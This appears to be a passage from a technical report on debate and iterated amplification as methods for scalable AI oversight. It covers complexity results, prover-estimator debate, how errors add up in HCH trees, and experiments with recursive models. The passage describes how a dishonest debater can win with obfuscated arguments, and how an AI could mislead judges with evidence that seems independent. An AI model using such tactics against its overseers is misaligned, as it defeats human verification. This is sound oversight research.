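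According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published a refutation along with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and Anthropic then released its own paper. Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, but only just. For a million variables, log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97, using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant hidden in the O. In November, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained proof that takes 18 pages.

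The new running time is not polynomial, so it does not change the complexity classes for HCH and debate. It also does not affect the proof that P and EXP differ, which does not use the hypothesis. The algorithm does not speed up all of NP. Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

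### What H can check without trusting the debaters

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate reaches only NP, not PSPACE, if H has to verify the result. Suppose H answers yes only when the transcript proves that yes is correct, however well or badly the debaters played. The transcript is then a polynomial-length proof that H can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. If H also wants to be certain of every no, those answers must have short proofs too.

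Any power debate gains beyond NP, up to PSPACE, comes from trusting the debaters to play skillfully, which may take a lot of computation. In the formula game, an honest debater has to know which value of each variable wins, which could mean searching exponentially many assignments. A liar only needs moves that the honest debater can't exploit. If two models with the same limited computing power play this game, the PSPACE theorem doesn't show that telling the truth is easier than lying.

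### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set a stricter standard, under which the honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They also count how often the judge must consult the oracle for human judgment.

Suppose a written procedure takes T steps, some of which ask for a person's judgment, and Alice claims that it ends with yes. The simplest protocol works like the circuit debate. Alice writes out every step, predicting the person's answers, and Bob points to a step he claims is wrong. H checks only that step, asking the person at most one question. An honest Bob can find Alice's first error by carrying out the procedure himself. If she made no errors, even an unlimited Bob has none to point to. For a contract with 10,000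 passages, Alice would predict 10,000 verdicts and the person would judge one passage.

The theorems give these costs, up to constant factors:

| Person's answers | Cross-examination | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Always the same | Yes | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Vary at random | Yes | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

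Here S is the memory the procedure uses and l is the length of a question to the person. Cross-examination lets H look up single places in Alice's record. Without it, the debaters repeatedly halve the computation, and H has to handle descriptions of the whole memory.

The last row allows for people who disagree with one another or change their minds. For each step, Alice states the probability of a yes. She and Bob then draw the answer together. Each gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a fresh copy of the other, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer is yes. This prevents Alice from choosing the random events to suit her, a problem Irving and colleagues had noticed with simulations.

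Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob objects, a group of raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to ¾.

The constant K measures how sensitive the result is. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result shifts by at most Kδ. In a long procedure, shifts of about 1/T per answer can add up to a large change, so K can be as large as T. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

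The constant can also be large. With the numbers in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million samples of one human judgment after Bob objects. The researchers also checked this theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants. The theorem establishes how the required resources grow, but its constants don't indicate how many raters a real debate would need.

The physical-machines argument doesn't apply to these results, because an honest debater needs only polynomial time. But the results cover a smaller class of problems, because a person must be able, in principle, to settle the question by checking a written argument of polynomial length. The theorems also cover problems where Alice first has to propose a solution, such as a research plan, but they take the solution as given and don't count the work of finding it. They also assume that the debaters can accurately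 predict the person's answer to any question.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out the full argument may take far too much work. For example, a model that writes software would have to document why every piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts in training that it can use quickly but a person can't judge.

Suppose an answer rests on 1,000 such shortcuts, and justifying each one to a person would take 1,000 steps. The full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice states the 1,000 results, Bob disputes one, and Alice justifies only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. The saving grows exponentially with the number of levels.

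But Bob has to know which result to dispute. The standard example where he may not know is a debate about whether a number is prime. If x is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(x−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by x. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors. A refinement of this test works well on numbers with hundreds of digits.

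Suppose Alice falsely claims that 91 is prime. To defend this, she claims that it has no factor in 2–3, none in 4–5, none in 6–7 and none in 8–9, which covers every possible factor up to √91 other than 1. The third claim is false because 7 divides 91, and Bob can easily find this out. Now suppose she instead claims that x is prime, where x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters can still tell that x isn't prime, but neither knows an efficient way to find the factors. Each time Alice divides a range, Bob has to guess which part to dispute, and he will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide x. H confirms that it doesn't, so Alice wins even though her original claim is false.

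This is an obfuscated argument, meaning that both sides know it contains a flaw but neither can find it. The example depends on factoring being hard, which is a separate assumption from ETH. A Bob with unlimited computation would factor x, so the problem doesn't appear under optimal play. Obfuscated arguments came up in earlier experiments with human debaters.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a possible defence in which Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she again claims that no range contains a factor, he can prove her wrong. This works only if Bob can create such questions along with their answers and Alice cannot tell them from the real ones.

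For some problems, Bob would find it hard to create even one solved example. One such problem is finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, gives a particular fixed output. If the output may vary from question to question, Bob can choose an input first and compute the output from it. A commenter also pointed out that the fresh copy could just say that it doesn't know. To hold that against Alice, one would need to show that the planted question is about as hard as the real one, and the researchers replied that they didn't know how to formalize this.

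### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, including how they depend on each other. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward only if she gets the direction of his error right, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimate.

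For example, suppose Alice makes a false claim that rests on 1,000 basic facts, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. She divides the claim into ten parts, picks one and divides it into ten, then does the same once more. Bob is certain that the whole claim is false. He thinks the false fact is equally likely to be in any of the first ten parts, so he gives each part a 90% probability of being true. Whichever parts Alice picks, he gives each of the ten parts 99% in the second round and 99.9% in the third.

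The person will probably find that the fact Alice reaches is true. That would have won her a recursive debate, but here Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so if she said it was too low, she earns 0.001 times the maximum reward for that round. Once in a thousand times she reaches the false fact and loses 0.999 times the maximum, so on average she gains nothing.

An honest Alice can have trouble for the same reason. Suppose all 1,000 facts are true, but Bob gives the same estimates. Each estimate is nearly right, but his conclusion about the whole claim is completely wrong, and Alice can gain very little by correcting the individual estimates. The protocol therefore provides no way to distinguish her valid argument from the obfuscated one.

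It therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. A division into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. If a conclusion requires ten sub-claims to be true, and all of them are, then ρ = 10, because the ten possible errors may never coincide. Now suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. Overturning that conclusion would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies. The paper calculates that ρ = 4 here, however many studies there are.

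The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the revision of July 2026 uses the definition above.

The corrected theorem covers problems in which both yes and no answers have proofs that a polynomial-time procedure can check with a person's help. Let d be the number of rounds of division and q the number of sub-claims in each. If Alice can answer every sub-question and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least

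1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob. Whatever strategy Alice follows, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where a smaller η requires more work from Bob. Stability matters only for the first guarantee. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit from it.

Bob's work is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², counting each consultation of Alice's strategy as one step. For the two guarantees to be useful together, η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), so his work grows at least as fast as ρ^(2(d+1)). Checking all the basic facts would take qᵈ checks, so the method saves work on deep arguments only if ρ² is less than q.

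Checking a computation by repeated halving doesn't meet this condition. Each part is correct only if both halves are, so q and ρ are both 2. For T steps there are log₂ T rounds, and Bob's bound grows at least as fast as T². The drug example needs more than 16 sub-claims per round, but then 2^(3q) is at least 2⁵¹, about 2 × 10¹⁵. These are worst-case bounds, and a trained Bob might need much less. Still, the theorem helps mainly with arguments that have plenty of redundant evidence, not with long chains in which every step is essential.

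The result partly meets Hubinger's request for guarantees away from equilibrium. The bound on Alice's payoff assumes that Bob responds well to whatever she does, but not that she plays well. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, but if her average payoff stays below a known threshold, the people training her can tell that training has failed or that her arguments are unsuitable.

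### Amplification

These theorems are all about debate. Guan and colleagues review this line of work in a 2026 paper and list several results for debaters with limited computing power, but none for amplification. Their review covers interactive proofs, so it could be missing a theorem stated in other terms. Hubinger's proofs for HCH still require M to be exactly optimal.

M can be nearly optimal and still give the wrong answer. Suppose H has to decide whether x, the product of two secret 300-digit primes, is prime. H splits the range of possible factors in half and asks M about each half. When only one candidate is left, H tests whether it divides x. Suppose also that M always answers that there is no factor. H relies on M's answers about the halves, so H also answers "no factor" for every range with more than one candidate. M therefore disagrees with H on only one question, the one where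 the smaller prime factor is the only candidate.

If the training questions are drawn uniformly from this tree, the chance of drawing that last question is less than 1 in 10²⁹⁹. M's average penalty can therefore be practically zero even though M wrongly answers that x is prime. At the exact optimum, M would have to get that last question right, and the correction would pass up through about 1,000 levels to the top. Here H could avoid the mistake by using the remainder test instead. For a problem without such a shortcut, H could not tell from the low penalty that the answer was wrong.

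## Finite trees, human error and trained recursive models

The theorems so far assume that H runs in polynomial time and never makes a mistake. A real person has a fixed amount of time, however long the question is, and is sometimes wrong. Training M to the exact optimum would not remove the errors, because M would then reproduce the tree's answers, including the wrong ones.

### Counting steps instead of comparing classes

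A problem's complexity class is a poor guide to whether a person can solve it in a day. Deciding whether a Sudoku of any size has a solution is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, but many people finish a newspaper Sudoku over breakfast. Multiplying a trillion numbers, the earlier example of a task in P, would take a person almost 32,000 years at one multiplication per second.

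A problem can also be in P without anyone knowing a polynomial-time algorithm for it. In 1988 Michael Fellows and Michael Langston showed that such an algorithm exists for deciding whether a network can be laid out in space without knotting any of its loops. Their proof, which rests on a theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour, did not provide the algorithm. The theorems about HCH likewise require only that a strategy for H exists, but a person would have to find it.

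*The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017) uses step counts instead of complexity classes. It is about what people can compute in their heads, for example whether someone could use a secret mental rule to produce passwords that an eavesdropper can't predict after seeing several of them. The eavesdropper has a powerful computer but may take at most 10²⁴ steps. The difference between polynomial and exponential time is irrelevant in this model because the inputs are small. Within 10²⁴ steps, an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps can handle inputs of up to 79 symbols, and a polynomial one that takes n¹² steps can handle up to 100.

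### Ten levels, ten questions and one day

One can describe an HCH tree in the same concrete way. In the comments under Christiano's post, cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve if each person had one day, could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

people, who together work 1.1 billion days, or about 3 million years. A billion of them are at the bottom and can't ask anyone else.

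If everyone sends all ten questions at once, the whole tree can finish in ten days, because each path from top to bottom contains ten people who each work for a day. If everyone waits for one reply before asking the next question, it takes 3 million years. A tree with ten levels is in P, just like a single H, so the complexity class does not distinguish one day of work from 3 million years.

Christiano guessed that this tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if messages could contain pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it doubted this because one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do all day, but nobody in the thread answered.

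The tree probably has enough working time to discover general relativity. About 230 years passed between Leibniz's first publication on calculus and Einstein's theory, and 13,000 people working full time for that long would also put in 3 million years. But many of the people who developed physics spent years learning it, whereas nobody in the tree ever has more than a day's experience of the problem. Pointers would let the copies write a textbook and pass it around, but each reader would still have only a day to use it. The tree would therefore have to split the work into parts that someone who isn't fluent in calculus can do, and it is unclear whether general relativity can be discovered that way.

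Some of the work would also be repeated. In the same thread, Vaniver pointed out that people in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes that depend on who the person is and how much time they have. Harth considers it an open question whether any person with an hour per question would make the tree superintelligent. The answer depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, roughly the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces for workers who see little of the whole. The theorems can't settle this because they use a procedure chosen to suit the problem.

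### How errors add up

Suppose a person gets each step wrong with probability 0.1%, independently of the other steps. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, the probability that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

In the ten-level tree, about 1.1 million people would make a mistake at this rate. How much this matters depends on how each person combines the replies. If someone chooses between two transit systems using many estimates, one wrong figure may not change the choice. The protocols for verifying human judgment required this kind of robustness. But if an answer is right only when all ten replies are right and the person combining them makes no mistake, a tree with four levels, or 1,111 people, gives the right answer about 33% of the time. A tree with five levels gives it about once in 67,000 attempts.

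### Majority votes

Voting can repair independent errors. If three copies carry out each step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake (assuming that any two mistakes agree, which is the worst case). With an error rate p, this has probability

3p² − 2p³,

which is about 3 in a million for p = 0.001. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds 99.7% of the time instead of 37%, for three times the work. In the ten-level tree, seven votes per question would give a 96% chance that no vote anywhere goes wrong.

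The seven copies would have to share the replies they receive. If each copy asked its own ten questions and seven more copies voted on every reply, the tree would need about 260 million times as many people. To share replies, the copies would first have to agree on the sub-questions. This is easy if they all follow a written procedure, but different people might divide the same question in different ways. The copies would also need a way to tell whether two answers in ordinary language agree.

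Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, work out how many votes a long chain needs when nothing later in the chain reveals a mistake. Let n be the number of steps and δ the acceptable probability that the chain fails. Let γ be the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most common wrong answer. In the worst case, the number of votes per step has to grow in proportion to

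log(n/δ) / γ².

Making the chain longer adds few votes per step, because doubling n adds only a constant to the logarithm. A small gap requires many more votes. If 51% of answers are right and 49% give the same wrong answer, each step needs about 100 times as many votes as with 60% and 40%.

The proof that fewer votes are not enough uses a hidden path through a branching tree. At every fork, including those off the right path, the model is somewhat more likely to point one way than the other, so nothing after a wrong turn reveals the mistake.

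The formula requires γ to be positive. If the wrong answer is more common, voting increases the error rate. When each copy is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a vote of 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

### Mistakes that all copies share

The same average error rate can come from independent errors or from questions that every copy gets wrong. Suppose every copy misjudges the same 0.1% of questions and answers the rest correctly. A chain of 1,000 randomly chosen questions then succeeds only 37% of the time, even if a million copies answer each question instead of one.

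This is a particular problem for HCH, because its members are copies of one person. In the formal model, copies always give the same answer to the same question, so asking it of another copy can never correct a mistake. Real people vary from day to day, so someone who misread a number may read it correctly the second time, but someone who holds a mistaken belief will probably still hold it the next day.

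Asking different people helps only if they make different mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that the biases of human judges are highly correlated, both over time and between judges. It also warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that seem independent but have the same source.

There are theorems on how to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, usually assuming that each part fails rarely and that failures are not too strongly related. AISI lists finding similar theorems about natural-language arguments as an open problem. Such a theorem would need an assumption about how people's mistakes are related, and that relationship is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer.

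### Checking steps and going back

Checking an answer can take less work than voting on it. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a checker accepts one in ten wrong answers and rejects one in ten right ones. When the checker rejects an answer, the model tries again. According to a formula by Zhao and colleagues, each check an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. One check reduces the error rate from 5% to about 0.58%, and two reduce it to about 0.065%. This again assumes that the checks err independently, so repeating the check doesn't help if the checker always accepts a particular wrong answer.

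Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026. They gave the model chains of 16 steps. In each step, it had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. It made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps. If the errors were independent, 45% of the chains would succeed, and 51 of the 100 tested did.

The researchers then had the model check its work after every four steps and redo all four if the check failed. With these checks, 99 out of 100 chains succeeded, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls instead of 16. The check was unusually easy because a program had already combined the formulas for the four steps into one. No program could do this for a legal or scientific argument.

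The error rate also varied widely across the steps of a chain, so the repeated answers did not fit a model of independent errors with a single rate. Choosing the number of votes from the average rate would underestimate how many the hardest steps need, and no number of votes is enough if the most common answer to a step is wrong.

### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

The first experiments with iterated amplification avoided human error altogether. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that split questions correctly. One of their tasks was the sum over binary patterns described earlier, and there were four others:

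| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Do half the rounds, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of this variable? | Find the values of the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Connected groups | What is the label of the group this point belongs to? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
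| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

A second model learned to imitate the program, so no task needed more than about 24,000 calls to the program. With M's help, the imitator then produced most of M's training examples. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but it needed no correct answers to the full questions. This supports the claim that learning to split a question can take far fewer expert examples than learning to answer it.

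Christiano and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of recursion for the repeated permutation and found that errors grew with depth. With M's help, the imitator was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than M was at the level below, because each answer needed several correct answers from M. The loss was small in this task, which had at most 63 rounds of the shuffle and therefore only a few levels.

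The researchers state that the experiments do not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The program always had a correct way to divide the question, and the training questions had to cover all the sub-questions that would come up.

### Training models to call themselves

Yang and colleagues, whose theorems about self-calling language models appeared earlier in this report, also trained two such models. After training, these models still make recursive calls when they answer a question, unlike M in Christiano and colleagues' experiment.

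The first task was SAT, which is like 3-SAT but allows clauses of any length. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on formulas written as word puzzles. They generated the training examples with DPLL, a standard search algorithm. DPLL sets one variable to true, simplifies the formula and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries false. Each call to the trained model handles one such choice and passes the rest of the search to a new call, much as H does in the tree for quantified formulas when every quantifier is ∃.

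The training puzzles were easy (4 to 19 clauses) or medium (20 to 30 clauses). On 100 test puzzles at each level, the model was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones (31 to 50 clauses). On the hard puzzles, four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, scored between 46% and 53%, about the same as guessing. The four models had no special training on the puzzles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. They are also far behind current models.

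The 64% is better than chance, but the model may have searched correctly on fewer than 64 puzzles. If its answer was no better than a coin toss whenever the search went wrong, it searched correctly on only about 28. Also, if a formula has no solution, a single call that wrongly reports one is enough to make the whole tree return yes.

The second task was to decide whether a player can force a win from a given position in 4-by-4 Go. An exact solver produced the correct searches, and Yang and colleagues trained small models with about 3 million parameters from scratch to reproduce them. They compared the recursive model with ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes all its reasoning into one growing text, and with PENCIL, a method in which the model can erase parts of that text. For the test on longer searches, they trained the models only on shorter ones.

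| | Chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole search correct, usual lengths | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole search correct, longer searches | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct winner, usual lengths | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct winner with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most symbols visible at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three methods usually name the correct winner, but chain of thought often does so without a valid search. There are only two possible answers and the board is small, so a model can be right by using a shortcut. The recursive model's advantage is clearest when it has to reproduce searches longer than any it was trained on. Even then, it gets only 38.5% of searches entirely right. If each search had 100 steps with independent errors, that result would require about 99% accuracy per step.

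A recursive call returns only its answer, so a wrong answer still reaches the caller, but mistakes in the working do not enter the text that other calls read. Yang and colleagues see this as partial protection against errors that build up.

In both tasks, a known algorithm determined how to split every question and the correct answer to it. The experiments show that a network can learn to carry out a recursive search and sometimes extend it to harder cases. They provide no evidence about questions that nobody knows how to split, or whose answers depend on a person's judgment.

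### Why it helps to see less

The recursive Go model did better on long searches even though it could see far less text. Yang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) tested a possible explanation for this kind of result in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained two networks of the same design to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, of which only the 6 is kept, and adding 1 gives 7. Both networks learned from the same computations, but one saw everything written so far and the other saw only the text of the current call.

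With enough training examples, both did almost perfectly on new expressions of the same kind. The difference appeared when the computations became longer than those in training, which had at most 595 symbols:

| Length compared with the training limit | Sees only the current call | Sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit to the limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
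| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

An accuracy of 10% is about what guessing the last digit would give. The recursive network also became less accurate on the longest computations, where some individual calls were longer than any in training.

According to Yang and colleagues, a network that sees everything can learn to ignore the irrelevant text with only slightly more complexity, but it can also learn a shortcut that works on every training example and fails elsewhere. To test this, they built six sets of expressions that each contained such a shortcut. In one set, a number returned deep inside the computation always equalled the final answer during training. When they removed this match, the network that saw everything still answered with that number 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive network, which couldn't see the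 number, was right 87.3% of the time. Across the six sets, the recursive network's accuracy was between 86.0% and 99.7%, compared with 0.3% to 14.7% for the network that saw everything.

They also prove that if a network sees only the current call and handled that call correctly in training, it will handle the same call correctly in any larger problem. Copies of H in weak HCH have this property too, because they can't see the rest of the tree. The guarantee doesn't cover calls that never appeared in training. The researchers also placed their shortcuts outside the current call, where the recursive network could not use them. The network could still learn a misleading pattern that appears inside a single call.

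### Fitting the tree into one model

In iterated amplification, M has to learn to give the tree's answer without running the tree. Christiano and colleagues argue that the tree doesn't have to be efficient for this to work. If a person with ten copies of M does even 10% better than one copy, M can learn from the improved answers and the next round starts with a better M, as long as M is able to learn each improvement.

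In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) found that a model may be too small to learn to do in a single call what a tree of its own copies can do. They arranged calls to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in a tree to solve competition mathematics problems. The calls at the bottom each proposed a solution, and those higher up combined several proposals into a new one. With 85 calls, the tree solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. They then trained the same model to write out the tree's work and answer in a single call, but its accuracy levelled off at about 36%.

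Adjusting more of the model's weights made little difference, but training a larger model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In smaller experiments with nested brackets and the puzzle game Sokoban, students of the same size also fell short of the search they were supposed to imitate, but larger students matched it.

Gai and colleagues explain this with an example about one-way streets. Suppose a model can only determine whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. A simple program that calls the model repeatedly and keeps a list of the junctions it has reached can determine whether there is a route across town. They prove that a network with a fixed number of layers can't do this by itself for every street map if the number of symbols it may write before answering is limited to a multiple of the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture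 in complexity theory. A longer chain of thought or a network with more layers could avoid the limit.

The theorems about HCH avoid this problem because they assume M has unlimited computing power. A real M of fixed size could stop improving even if every H split its questions perfectly. The mathematics experiment doesn't show that iterated amplification would stop at the same point, because the researchers trained the student on whole trees at once, while amplification adds one level at a time. They also used known answers to keep only the training examples in which the tree was right.

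Strong models may gain less from a tree. Gai and colleagues also tried QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained specifically to write mathematical proofs. None of the trees with up to seven calls clearly improved its results, although one with 40 calls did.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem used the previous answer. When the model received a whole chain at once, it found the correct final answer for 65 of 70 chains. When it solved each problem separately, with only the earlier answer it needed, and then checked its work, it solved all 70. The separate calls used about two and a half times as much input text in total. The gain was only five chains, on a task that the model could nearly always do without splitting up the chains.
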